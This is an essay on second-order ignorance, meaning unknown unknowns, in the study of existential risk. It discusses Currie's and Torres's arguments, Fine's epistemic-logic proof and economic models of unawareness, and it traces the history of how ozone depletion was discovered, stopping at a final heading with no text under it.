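# Second-order ignorance in the study of existential risk: how to investigate without knowing which disciplines or variables will matter

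## What second-order ignorance is and why it arises for existential risk

Second-order ignorance is not knowing what one does not know, so that one lacks the question as well as the answer. The idea comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge, and it matters a good deal in the study of existential risk, the field that tries to understand and prevent the worst things that could happen to humanity. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so nobody has a tested list of what might cause one. Nor does anyone know for certain which sciences it would take to draw up that list. The philosopher Adrian Currie makes this last point in *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science* (2018).

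An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition covering only extinction would be too narrow. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the worry is about dying out early. Some futures would also be about as bad even though people survived. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can carry. Including such futures makes it easier to overlook something important, because more disciplines could be relevant. The history of dictatorships,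 for example, becomes relevant once permanent totalitarianism counts as an existential risk. Currie prefers a looser definition, which he admits is idiosyncratic, on which an existential risk is a threat to the existence of anything at all (crossing the road is a personal one), but Currie's paper is about threats to the species or to civilisation.

Astronomers know that asteroids strike the Earth, so they can ask whether a large one will do so in the next hundred years. To the extent that they cannot answer, their ignorance is first-order. Second-order ignorance is not knowing that there is a question to ask. A diligent person in 1850 who tried to list everything that could end civilisation would have left out nuclear war because they had never thought of it, not because they judged it unlikely. Further work on plague and famine would not have brought them any closer to the idea.

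The popular names for the two conditions are "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Engineers and officials in American defence procurement used both phrases in the 1960s, but US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made them famous in February 2002. He described unknown unknowns as "the ones we don't know we don't know" and added that they tend to be the difficult ones (quoted in Torres, 2015, *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*). *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) defines them as future contingencies that matter and that lack a description beforehand. Examples always come from the past or from other people, because anyone who could name a current example of their own would already know that they didn't know it. *Ignorance of ignorance* (Fine, 2017) goes further and argues that, under plausible assumptions, knowledge of second-order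 ignorance is impossible.

### Missing hazards, variables and disciplines

An investigator may fail to consider a hazard, meaning an event or process that could cause a catastrophe. They may know of the hazard but miss a variable that affects how likely or how severe the catastrophe is. They may also never think of a discipline whose practitioners would have pointed out the hazard or the variable.

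A scenario from Torres shows how researchers can recognize a hazard yet miss a variable that affects how many people it kills. The loss of species has weakened the world's ecosystems, though not to the point of collapse. A regional nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan then kills two billion people and pushes the ecosystems past a critical threshold, which raises the toll to six billion. Torres made up the numbers for illustration, but the sequence of events is realistic enough. Nuclear war is on everybody's list of hazards, but the condition of the ecosystems when the war begins is missing from the analysis. An ecologist would ask about it, while a strategist who studies arsenals and alliances would have no reason to.

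These oversights differ in their consequences. A missing variable spoils the estimate for one hazard, or perhaps several, and a missing hazard leaves the list incomplete. A missing discipline could hide any number of hazards and variables that its practitioners would have noticed, and it leaves no one to point out the omission. It can also be the easiest oversight to fix, because although the discipline sometimes does not exist yet, it often already has its own journals and conferences, and researchers only lack a reason to consult it.

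### Ignorance is not uncertainty about a probability

Currie calls the same thing "2nd-Order Uncertainty" in the heading of the relevant section and "2nd-order ignorance" a few pages later. The first name can be confusing because in psychology, statistics and machine learning it already means uncertainty about a probability.

Dewitt, Fenton and colleagues (2020), in *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty*, explain the usual meaning with an odd-shaped die. After seeing one win in three rolls, a player's best guess for the chance of winning is 33%, but so few rolls leave many other values possible. Their main example is a hit-and-run accident. Of the cabs that could have done it, 90% belong to a green company and 10% to a blue company. A witness who named the colour correctly four times out of five in an earlier test says the cab was blue. The paper therefore treats the witness's accuracy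 as a spread of possible values, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 16.3%. Adding the testimony to a Bayesian network, a standard tool for updating linked probabilities, raises the chance that the cab was blue from 10% to 30.7%. It also lowers the estimate of the witness's accuracy to 71.9%, because a blue cab was unlikely to begin with.

So one can calculate with second-order uncertainty in the usual sense. But if the car belonged to a third company that nobody had thought of, the calculation would omit that possibility and still divide 100% of the probability between green and blue, however much testimony came in.

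*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a machine-learning paper, uses notation that makes the limit exact. Suppose there are *K* possible outcomes. A first-order distribution θ assigns each of them a probability, and the *K* probabilities sum to one. A second-order distribution *Q* then assigns a probability (or a density) to each candidate θ. *Q* is widely spread for somebody who is very unsure and narrow for somebody with plenty of data, but *K* is the same for both. No θ includes an outcome numbered *K* + 1, so no *Q* can express any degree of belief in it.

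Economists draw the same distinction. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) separates two research programmes, one about which probabilities to assign to a complete list of states of the world, and the other about "unawareness" of states the decision-maker has never imagined. Currie has this kind of unawareness in mind, and "ignorance" is the better word for it.

### Currie's account of the epistemic situation

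A field's epistemic situation, in Currie's terms, consists of the obstacles to knowledge in that field and the resources for overcoming them. A biologist who studies the development of fruit flies can repeat fine-grained experiments as often as necessary. A pharmacologist who wants to know what a drug does to people relies on randomised trials, partly because invasive laboratory work on human subjects would be unethical. Their epistemic situations differ, so it would be silly to judge one scientist by the methods of the other. Currie describes four obstacles to studying existential risk, but notes that not every such risk presents all four and that other fields face some of them too.

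Existential catastrophes would be unique events, and building a model of something normally requires several examples of it. The geological record supplies some examples for natural hazards, since asteroid impacts and eruptions leave traces from which scientists can work out how often they occur and how they affect climate and life. Our species has also survived roughly a hundred thousand years of these hazards, which Currie takes as tentative evidence that it will survive the next hundred years. There is no similar evidence for human-made dangers, because humanity has no track record of surviving them.

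Even the reassuring view of natural hazards is open to challenge, because of an observation selection effect that Torres (2016) describes in *A New Doomsday Argument*. Whether planet-destroying disasters are common or rare, any observers who look back will find that their own planet has escaped so far. Survival is therefore weak evidence about hazards that would have left no observers. This objection is weaker for smaller impacts and eruptions, which leave both survivors and geological evidence. It is strongest for hazards nobody has identified, where past survival is often the only evidence available.

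Currie's next obstacle is that the systems involved are "wild", a term from earlier work with Kirsten Walsh. A wild system is high in interference, meaning that its parts depend on one another so heavily that it is hard to tell what any single part does. It is also high in noise, meaning that outside shocks keep disturbing it and nobody can isolate it for study. Currie's example is an extreme solar flare, which by the paper's account would knock out all satellites, temporarily remove the ozone layer and kill the roughly half a million people in the air at the time. No single science covers how the damage would spread from these first effects through trade, transport, health care and politics, each of which reacts to the others. Currie treats wildness and second-order ignorance as separate obstacles, but wildness surely leads to second-order ignorance. The more ways the parts of a system can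 affect one another, the more variables there are to miss, even when the hazard itself is familiar.

Currie explains second-order ignorance with a model from philosophy that treats research as exploration of a landscape. Each position stands for a way of approaching a topic, its height stands for the importance of what one would find there, and scientists look for peaks. In the ordinary version, they do not know where the peaks are. According to Currie, students of existential risk also do not know whether there are few peaks or many, or what the landscape's dimensions are, because they do not know what the possible sources of risk are. Currie infers that the field should be exploratory and should look for systematic ways of identifying sources of risk. This point partly supports the paper's larger thesis that such a field needs "hot" searches, which leap to distant ideas, more than "cold"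 ones, which work through nearby ideas.

The last obstacle is public attention. Human extinction attracts film-makers and journalists, so a young science will make many of its mistakes in public. Policy-makers may take an early result too seriously and act rashly. Or the field may lose credibility after a run of apparent false alarms, though with improbable events it is hard to tell a false alarm from a real danger that happened not to materialise. Currie also draws on Wiener's idea of a "tragedy of the uncommons", the tendency of people and institutions to neglect very rare disasters. People have no memories of such events, their concern can shrink as the number of victims grows, and the courts and regulators that normally punish carelessness might not survive the disaster.

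Publicity concerns the reception of knowledge more than its production, but it also affects what investigators hear. A scientist who raises a safety concern about a promising technology risks their standing, Currie notes, and funding and young researchers can leave a field quickly once it looks disreputable. Some hazards may therefore be missing from the list because the people best placed to notice them have good reasons to keep quiet.

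Currie does not think these problems make the study of existential risk hopeless. Palaeontologists and archaeologists also study events they cannot repeat, from scraps of evidence, and they make progress by speculating freely, borrowing methods from wherever they can and reasoning from partial analogies. However, palaeontologists have an advantage over researchers of existential risk, because they know that the dinosaurs died out and can work backwards from the bones.

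### From unknown threats to unknown disciplines

Investigators who do not know what the threats are must still decide whom to invite to study them. Currie approaches this problem through the idea of a crisis discipline, which comes from the biologist Michael Soulé's *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985). Soulé wrote that conservation biology is to ecology what surgery is to physiology or war is to political science, and that in a crisis discipline "one must act before knowing all the facts". For example, when Indonesia set up national parks in Western New Guinea, under pressure from logging and resettlement, no biologist had ever visited two of the largest areas recommended for protection. The advisers thought that species found nowhere else probably lived there, and later expeditions proved them right. The government fixed the park boundaries in 1981, and later development ruled out all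 but minor changes to them.

A crisis discipline's urgent practical goal also determines who belongs to it. Soulé's other comparison was with cancer biology, which takes questions and methods from many sciences, not all of them biological. Anyone who recommends where to put a national park should consider the indigenous people who live there, the local economy and the logging profits forgone, so conservation biology needs the social sciences as well as genetics and biogeography. Soulé also counted ethical postulates, such as that the diversity of organisms is good, as part of the field. Currie says that a crisis discipline consists of whatever expertise helps to achieve its goal, which is why conservation biology includes vets and land managers.

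Currie then applies the principle to existential risk, writing that, given second-order ignorance, "it's actually unclear which disciplines will matter". The implied reasoning is that, because the field aims to prevent existential catastrophes, a discipline belongs to it if its expertise helps do so. Whether it helps depends on what could cause such a catastrophe and through which variables. Investigators do not have a complete list of the causes or the variables, so they cannot have a complete list of the disciplines either.

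The argument is sound as far as it goes, and "unclear" is the right word for its conclusion, but investigators already know some of the relevant disciplines. Astronomers, epidemiologists and nuclear physicists plainly belong because they study hazards already on the list. It remains unclear which other specialists belong.

The difficulty is greater for existential risk than the comparison with Soulé's field suggests. Conservation biologists can watch a population decline, and oncologists can examine a tumour. When they lack some kind of expertise, their failures accumulate and can be traced back to what was missing. Students of existential risk cannot learn this way, because the first failure to prevent an existential catastrophe would also be the last, or would leave very few people able to learn from it. The problem is also circular, though Currie's half-sentence covers only one side of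 it. Investigators need to know the hazards to choose the disciplines, but they learn about the hazards largely through the disciplines.

### Which ignorance investigation can reduce

Some second-order ignorance may be impossible for humans to overcome. Torres distinguishes knowledge-relative risks, which are unknowable at the present state of science, from mind-relative risks, which are unknowable to human minds. Investigation can reduce ignorance only of the knowledge-relative kind.

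Torres uses the motor car as an example of a knowledge-relative risk. In the early twentieth century people welcomed it as the cure for cities full of horse manure, and Torres says climatology was not yet advanced enough for anybody to see what the exhaust would do to the climate. But part of the necessary theory already existed. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a calculation of how carbon dioxide in the air warms the ground, which the people who planned streets and bought cars had no reason to read.

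That case looks more like a third category from Torres's earlier essay, which Torres considers less relevant to existential risk. In the essay's example, a man in Florida ignores the news and drives into a hurricane that meteorologists had forecast. Torres calls this ignorance person-relative because the storm was an unknown unknown only for the driver. Torres may be too quick to set this category aside. A whole research community can be unaware of what researchers in a nearby discipline already know, and the remedy then is to find those researchers, which is much faster than waiting for new science.

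Where the relevant science doesn't yet exist, Torres advises developing it faster. In Torres's example, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is six years away and would be catastrophic. Only a "Theory X", ten years away, could reveal the danger. If physicists completed the theory in five years, they could call the experiment off. But this assumes that only the theory speeds up. If all of physics moves twice as fast, the theory arrives in year five, two years after the experiment. The example therefore supports developing safety-relevant knowledge first rather than accelerating science in general.

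Torres illustrates mind-relative risks with a chipmunk. Its brain cannot form the concept of an electron, let alone a gamma-ray burst, so it cannot suspect some of the dangers it faces. Human brains also evolved, and there may be a "Theory Z" whose concepts no human could grasp. Torres thinks only a mind built differently could see such risks, and takes this as a reason to create superintelligence. On this view, we should also raise our estimate of the probability of annihilation, whatever it now is.

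The analogy makes it plausible that such risks exist but doesn't indicate how many there are, so it gives no reason to raise an estimate that already allows for unimagined risks. The category is also probably smaller than Torres suggests. Avoiding a danger requires predicting it, and humans, unlike chipmunks, have equations and instruments that can yield predictions about things nobody can imagine. The earlier essay concedes, for example, that physicists handle a fourth spatial dimension mathematically although nobody can picture one.

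Nobody can sort undiscovered hazards into these categories in advance. Someone listing hazards in 1850 could not have known whether better physics would reveal the missing ones or whether they were beyond human understanding. They could have found out only by doing more physics.

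## What investigators can truthfully say about their own ignorance

Currie argues that "our 2nd order ignorance" makes it uncertain which disciplines will matter. This argument requires investigators to be able to say, on good grounds, that they are second-order ignorant. Fine's result seems to rule this out, because it implies that nobody can know this premise, which makes it a weak basis for an argument. Whether it does rule this out depends on exactly what the investigators claim.

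### Fine's definitions

Fine uses modal logic, which began as the logic of necessity and possibility. Philosophers also apply it to knowledge. For any statement *p*, *Kp* means "one knows that *p*". The symbol ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and".

- One is ignorant whether *p* if one knows neither *p* nor its opposite: *Ip* = ¬*Kp* ∧ ¬*K*¬*p*.
- One is Rumsfeld ignorant of *p* if one is ignorant whether *p* and does not know that one is: *Ip* ∧ ¬*KIp*.
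- One is second-order ignorant whether *p* if one knows neither that *Ip* is true nor that it is false: *IIp* = ¬*KIp* ∧ ¬*K*¬*Ip*.

Suppose an engineer is convinced that a valve is shut when it is open. She doesn't know that it is shut, because it isn't, and she doesn't know that it is open, because she believes the opposite. So she is ignorant whether the valve is shut. She doesn't know that she is ignorant, because she thinks she knows the answer. She also doesn't know that she is not ignorant, because that is false. She is therefore both Rumsfeld ignorant and second-order ignorant.

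If a colleague then makes her doubt whether she checked the valve, she comes to know that she doesn't know whether it is shut. Her second-order ignorance ends, and only ordinary ignorance remains. She never knew that she was second-order ignorant. Fine's theorem is that, given certain assumptions about knowledge, nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant.

### Why nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant

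The assumptions are those of a system called S4. One is that people know only truths, so *Kp* implies *p*. Another, a standard idealisation, is that people know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. The most important is positive introspection, the assumption that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, so *Kp* implies *KKp*. On this view, nobody can know the date of a battle while being unsure whether they know it or are just guessing.

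The proof has four steps.

1. Second-order ignorance implies ignorance. Suppose somebody is not ignorant whether *p*, because they know that *p*. By positive introspection they know that they know it, so they can work out that they are not ignorant whether *p*. But then they are not second-order ignorant, which requires being unable to tell. The same reasoning applies if they know that ¬*p*.
2. Second-order ignorance implies Rumsfeld ignorance. Somebody who is second-order ignorant does not know that they are ignorant whether *p*, by definition, and by step 1 they are ignorant whether *p*. Together these make up Rumsfeld ignorance.
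3. Nobody can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant. Suppose somebody knew that *Ip* ∧ ¬*KIp*. They would know the first half, which gives *KIp*. The second half would have to be true, because people know only truths, and that gives ¬*KIp*. This is a contradiction.
4. Nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant. Anybody who knew it could infer, by step 2, that they were Rumsfeld ignorant, and step 3 has ruled that out.

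Step 3 applies a result from the logician Frederic Fitch (1963) that nobody can know both that a particular claim is true and that they don't know it.

By step 4, somebody who is second-order ignorant does not know that they are. They also do not know that they are not, since that would be false. So they are ignorant whether they are second-order ignorant, which is third-order ignorance, and the same reasoning leads to every higher order. For any *p*, a person either knows whether *p*, or is ignorant and knows it, or is ignorant at every order. Fine compares this last condition to a black hole with "no epistemic escape". The phrase is a little dramatic, since the engineer got out as soon as her colleague spoke, although she could not have known that she was in this condition while she was in it.

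Taking an inventory doesn't always help either. Fine points out that, by the theorem, one can't in general list everything one knows, see that the list is complete, and conclude that one doesn't know whatever is missing. The engineer would put "the valve is shut" on her list and could not see that it didn't belong there.

A stronger system, S5, adds negative introspection: whoever does not know something knows that they don't know it. Someone who is ignorant whether *p* then knows that they know neither *p* nor ¬*p*, so they know that they are ignorant, and second-order ignorance cannot occur. But S5 is far too strong for the study of overlooked possibilities. For example, the economist Oliver Hart planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid putting the driveway where he wanted it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*,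 use this case to argue that it would be absurd to say that someone in this position knew that they did not know about the rules.

### Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

Fine's theorem concerns a particular statement *p*, and Currie does not name one. Currie's phrase most naturally means that some hazard, variable or discipline matters but is not on anybody's list. Investigators can know this without knowing what the missing item is. Similarly, a proofreader who has just finished a 600-page book can be sure they missed at least one misprint, but they can't point to it because they would have corrected any they noticed.

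Dekel and colleagues similarly find it "quite plausible" that a person knows they are unaware of something, but "completely unreasonable" that the person knows precisely what it is.

Being vague is not always enough, however. Fine also considers ignorance about a subject matter, represented by a finite list of statements, such as statements about which candidates will win Senate seats. Nobody can know that they are second-order ignorant about at least one item on such a list. Suppose a committee knew this about a list of three hazards, and suppose it is in fact second-order ignorant about the first. Then, for all it knows, it already knows the answer about that hazard. If it did, its original claim would still have to be true, so it would have to be second-order ignorant about the second or third hazard. The same reasoning rules out each of these in turn, leaving no hazard that could make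 the claim true.

This argument works only if the list of possibilities is finite. Suppose that, however many hazards there are, investigators know there are at least that many but cannot rule out any larger number. If there are ten, they do not know whether there are exactly ten. But for all they know there are eleven, in which case they would know that there were not ten. So they cannot tell whether they are ignorant about the number ten, which makes them second-order ignorant about it. The same would be true of eleven if there were eleven hazards, and so on without limit. The investigators can therefore know that there is *some* number about which they are second-order ignorant, though they can't know which. Every assumption of S4 holds in this example.

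Currie's premise requires even less than this. Let *q* be the statement "our list leaves out at least one hazard". Investigators can consider *q*, look for evidence about it, and know that they don't know whether it is true. They might even learn that it is true. Either way, they would be describing a known unknown, namely whether the list is complete. Their ignorance is second-order only with respect to the particular hazards missing from the list. "Our second-order ignorance" is a slightly misleading name for what Currie needs, but the premise is consistent with Fine's theorem.

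### Other people and earlier selves

The contradiction in Fine's proof arises only if the knower and the ignorant person are the same person at the same time. A historian can know that somebody listing the threats to civilisation in 1850 was ignorant about nuclear war and did not know they were ignorant. People can also say this about their past selves, as the engineer can once she goes back to look at the valve.

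*Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of the economic literature, gives the example of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off the price, which a potential buyer has never thought of. The buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20, which has never occurred to the owner. Each can name what the other has overlooked but not what they have overlooked themselves.

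Either of them could reasonably wonder whether they are in the same position as the other. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, build a formal model of this inference. They start from a stricter position than Dekel and colleagues, showing that under the standard logical interpretations of belief and awareness, a player in a game cannot believe that there are propositions they are unaware of. But they argue that a player with limited powers of reasoning can still have inductive support for that possibility, both from their own past experience and from seeing that other players' awareness is limited.

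This is the most useful way around Fine's theorem for investigators because it also provides evidence. An investigator who has found gaps in earlier lists, or in colleagues' lists, has reason to expect gaps in the current one. The conclusion is only probable, and it is weaker if the current list was made with a better method than the earlier ones.

### Asserting what one cannot know

Investigators can't avoid the theorem by claiming belief instead of knowledge. Fine notes that the proof still works if we replace the assumption that people know only truths with the weaker assumption that their beliefs are consistent. If someone's beliefs are consistent, and they always believe that they believe what they believe, they cannot believe that they are second-order undecided about a given *p*.

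In *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, Carrara and colleagues grant that in S4 nobody can know that they are Rumsfeld ignorant or second-order ignorant, but argue that it can be justifiable to assert both. In their logic, statements are true or false, and an assertion is justified when a proof of its content exists. If there is a proof of a statement, then nobody knows that the statement is false, but it doesn't follow that anybody knows that it is true. So there can be a proof that somebody is second-order ignorant even if that person never comes to know it.

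The difficulty is that Carrara and colleagues assign the proof to an idealised subject distinct from the ignorant person. They admit that if the two were the same, that person would have both a proof of a statement and a proof of not knowing it, which they call a "puzzling situation". Investigators who describe their own ignorance are in that situation, because they are making an assertion about themselves. In practice, then, the proposal is another case of attributing ignorance to somebody else.

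One of the paper's examples is more helpful than its logic. The neuroscientist Stuart Firestein says the strategies researchers had used for vision, hearing and touch do not work for smell, so the brain must handle smell in some other way, and nobody has any idea what that is. Carrara and colleagues offer this as something scientists can assert but cannot know. But scientists do seem to know it, because the failure of the old strategies is good evidence that they are missing one. Investigators can therefore have grounds for saying that something is missing before they can say what it is.

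### Giving up positive introspection

Carrara and colleagues also call Fine's analysis an artefact of the formal system. The objection has some merit, because positive introspection is open to doubt. Philosophers often imagine an examinee who learned the date of a battle years ago and gives it correctly, but thinks it was a guess. If the examinee knows the date, they don't know that they know it. It also seems to make perfect sense to say "I can't tell whether I know this or not", yet in S4 nobody could know that about themselves.

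Fine agrees that positive introspection is a controversial assumption. Dropping it gives the weaker system T, in which any pattern of ignorance across the orders is consistent and people can know of their ignorance at any order. But step 3 of the proof doesn't use this assumption, so Rumsfeld ignorance remains unknowable.

| System | What it assumes about knowledge | Second-order ignorance | Rumsfeld ignorance |
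|---|---|---|---|
| T | People know only truths | Possible, and one can know of it | Possible, but one cannot know of it |
| S4 | As T, and whoever knows something knows that they know it | Possible, but one cannot know of it | Possible, but one cannot know of it |
| S5 | As S4, and whoever does not know something knows that they do not | Impossible | Impossible |

The logician Jie Fan (2025) shows in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* that, under Fine's definitions, Rumsfeld ignorance can be expressed using only the notion of ignorance, which makes some of Fine's results trivial. To fix this, Fan separates knowing *whether* something is so from knowing *that* it is so, and makes knowing whether the less demanding of the two. Rumsfeld ignorance then no longer implies second-order ignorance. But if both kinds of knowledge obey the rules of S4, people still cannot know that they have either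 kind of ignorance, and the result about finite lists still holds.

In another paper, *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, Fan (2023) uses logics much weaker than S4 and cites critics who find it "quite problematic" that in S4 every higher order of ignorance reduces to the second. In the published version (2026), Fan shows that this reduction fails in all of the paper's systems. The claim that second-order ignorance brings ignorance of every higher order therefore depends heavily on S4, while the claim that people cannot know they are Rumsfeld ignorant needs much weaker assumptions.

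Rejecting S4 does little for the study of existential risk. People who know that they are second-order ignorant in system T are like the examinee, who has a question in mind but can't tell whether they know the answer. Currie is concerned with questions that nobody has asked. Rumsfeld ignorance is closer to that situation, but giving up positive introspection does not make it knowable.

### When the possibility is missing altogether

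The engineer had at least thought about the valve, whereas someone who is unaware of a possibility, in the economists' sense, has not thought of it at all. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor fifty years before they wrote, who was unaware of AIDS in the sense that the doctor did not foresee such a disease. Being unable to answer the question "What is AIDS?" is a different kind of ignorance, because anyone who heard the question would know at once that they did not know the answer.

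Their paper asks whether the usual model of uncertainty can represent such a person. The model consists of a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event *E* is a set of states, *K*(*E*) is the set of states in which the person knows that *E* has happened, and *U*(*E*) is the set in which they are unaware of *E*. Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about unawareness:

- Somebody who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they don't know.
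- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event.
- Somebody who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Now suppose somebody is unaware of *E*. By the last assumption, they are unaware of their own unawareness, so by the first, they do not know that they do not know that they are unaware of *E*. But by the middle assumption, "they do not know that they are unaware of *E*" is true in every state, which makes it a logical truth in this kind of model. The unaware person therefore fails to know a logical truth. In symbols, *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU*(*E*) = ¬*K*(Ω). If people know all logical truths, as most models assume, then *K*(Ω) is the whole of Ω and nobody is ever unaware of anything.

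Dekel and colleagues then try a weaker requirement, that people know trivial truths only about the things they are aware of. It still follows that anybody who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. They attribute this to the model's states, which serve both as the analyst's description of the world and as the person's own. A possibility that has never occurred to somebody should be neither true nor false in the states that person considers. Rathke (2023) disagrees, arguing in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that one should instead revise the assumption about logical truths, and that the standard model can then accommodate unawareness.

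Most later models give people different sets of possibilities. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) allows for unawareness among several people at once. In the version Schipper describes, some state spaces are richer than others, and the buyer of the firm reasons in one that leaves out the lawsuit. Li's model (2009), which Schipper also describes, starts from a set of yes-or-no questions, and people differ in awareness because they have different subsets in mind. Li's model comes closest to the ignorance that troubles Currie.

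These models also limit what we can conclude about existential risk from Fine's theorem. In S4, people know every logical truth, including "either there will be a nuclear war or there will not", even if nobody has ever thought of nuclear weapons. They can misjudge what they know, but their model of the world includes every possibility. Fine's proof therefore does not strictly apply to a hazard that nobody has conceived of. The economists assume the corresponding claim about unawareness rather than proving it, because it is hard to see how anybody could know that they had never thought of AIDS without thinking of AIDS. So on either approach, investigators cannot name the particular item they are overlooking.

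### A defensible form of words

A careful statement should therefore be about the list. It should also carry a date, because a list can grow, and somebody who becomes aware of a new hazard will have to revise their other beliefs as well. How strongly investigators word it depends on their evidence. If they have only failed to show that the list is complete, they can say "We do not know whether our list is complete", which is ordinary ignorance that they can know they have. If they also have evidence of earlier omissions, they can say something stronger:

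> "As of this date, our list is probably missing at least one hazard, variable or discipline that matters, and we cannot say which. We think it is incomplete because earlier lists made in similar ways left out things that mattered."

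## How missing variables and disciplines hid past dangers

Anyone who argues that today's list of dangers is incomplete because earlier lists were incomplete needs examples from the past. Research on the ozone layer, nuclear war and mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has yet made, provides three. In each case, capable people worked on a subject for years but left out something that others knew or could have found out. The omissions differ a good deal, and some support the argument better than others.

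### Ozone depletion

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km up, absorbs the sun's most harmful ultraviolet light. By the early 1970s researchers knew that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and they worried about exhaust from supersonic aircraft. They overlooked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, because the relevant knowledge was split between separate lines of research. James Lovelock had found one of these gases in every air sample taken on a voyage from England to Antarctica, and his measurements implied that the atmosphere held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made. Stolarski and Cicerone had worked out in 1973 that chlorine could destroy ozone, but they were considering chlorine from volcanoes and space shuttle exhaust.

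Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, put these facts together in 1974. They were outsiders. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that neither of them had any significant experience with the chemistry of the atmosphere, and that the grant came from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had been paying for work on radioactive tracers since 1956. They simply wanted to know what eventually happens to a CFC molecule. It doesn't dissolve in rain or react with anything in the lower air, so it drifts upwards for decades until, at about 25 or 30 km, ultraviolet light breaks it up and frees a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

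- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and starts the cycle again. Rowland estimates that each atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. The inertness of CFCs had been a clue, since, as Molina and Rowland pointed out, the property that made them so useful also keeps them in the air for so long.

Their warning was correct, but the models that followed it badly underestimated the damage. According to Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, scientists expected total ozone to fall by a few per cent and did not expect the loss to be observable until the twenty-first century. Their models included only reactions between gases, in which most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere ends up in two "reservoir" gases, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that do not destroy ozone. The models therefore predicted the worst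 losses near 40 km, where there is little ozone.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984 (100 units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick). Later measurements placed most of the loss between about 12 and 25 km, far below the altitude where models had predicted it.

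What the models lacked was the chemistry of cloud particles, which works as follows.

1. In winter, winds trap the air over Antarctica, which cools to about −80 °C. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere.
2. On the surface of the cloud particles the two reservoir gases react with each other and release chlorine gas: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.
3. The sun returns in spring and splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone.
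4. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles. This leaves little nitrogen dioxide in the air, and without nitrogen dioxide the chlorine can't turn back into chlorine nitrate.

Solomon and colleagues proposed this mechanism in 1986. Expeditions that year and the next found about a hundred times as much ClO over Antarctica as gas reactions could explain. The explanation was still incomplete, because the lower polar stratosphere contains so few free oxygen atoms that the 1974 cycle hardly runs there, and the alternative Solomon's group had suggested was too slow to destroy the ozone so early in the spring. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina described a previously unrecognised cycle in which two ClO molecules combine. It accounts for about 75% of the loss, and reactions with bromine account for about 20%.

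The cloud hypothesis came twelve years after the first warning but only about one year after the report of the ozone hole. It required expertise from chemists who study reactions on surfaces and from people who observe polar clouds. The clouds were already known, and Robert Falcon Scott described an iridescent one in his diary in August 1911. *Polar Stratospheric Clouds and the Ozone Hole* (1991) notes that people had observed them for a century or more and, for most of that time, had considered them beautiful but relatively unimportant.

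The gap in the chemistry was a known unknown, at least to Molina and Rowland, who wrote in 1974 that their calculations covered only gases and that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere. Rowland's lecture cites an early paper on the cloud reactions that he and a colleague gave at a meeting in 1984, the year before the hole became public. But nobody had suspected that the particles would matter so much, or that they would matter most over Antarctica.

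The most promising early sign came from measurements that Noxon published in 1978. Nitrogen dioxide fell so abruptly towards the poles that researchers called the drop the "Noxon cliff". Nobody could explain it at the time, but the cloud chemistry was the cause. Solomon thinks that if scientists had understood the cliff better in the early 1980s, they might arguably have predicted the ozone hole before anybody saw it.

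### Measurements that do not depend on the list

The ozone researchers also had a way to check for causes that nobody had listed. If CFCs were disappearing from the lower air by some route that Rowland and Molina hadn't thought of, less would reach the stratosphere. Testing each suggested route separately could never rule this out, so chemists compared the total amount that industry had released with the amount still in the air. This gave the combined rate of all removal processes, including, in Rowland's words, "those not yet specifically identified". By 1995 the best estimate of the lifetime of the gas Lovelock had measured was 50 years, within the range of 40 to 55 years from the original calculations, which assumed that there was no important route in the lower air.

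The instrument at Halley Bay similarly measured how much ozone was left overhead, whatever had destroyed the rest, so it could reveal a loss even if no model included the cause.

Averaging such measurements in the wrong way can still hide a change. In 1985 several statistical studies of the northern hemisphere found no significant loss of ozone. Neil Harris and Rowland then split the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which goes back to 1931, into twelve monthly records. They found significantly less ozone after 1970 in several autumn and winter months. Analyses of the whole year had hidden this loss because ozone varies much more from year to year between January and April than between July and October. An international panel later found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. The missing variable was the time of year, and finding it took no new data or discipline.

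### The story about the satellite software

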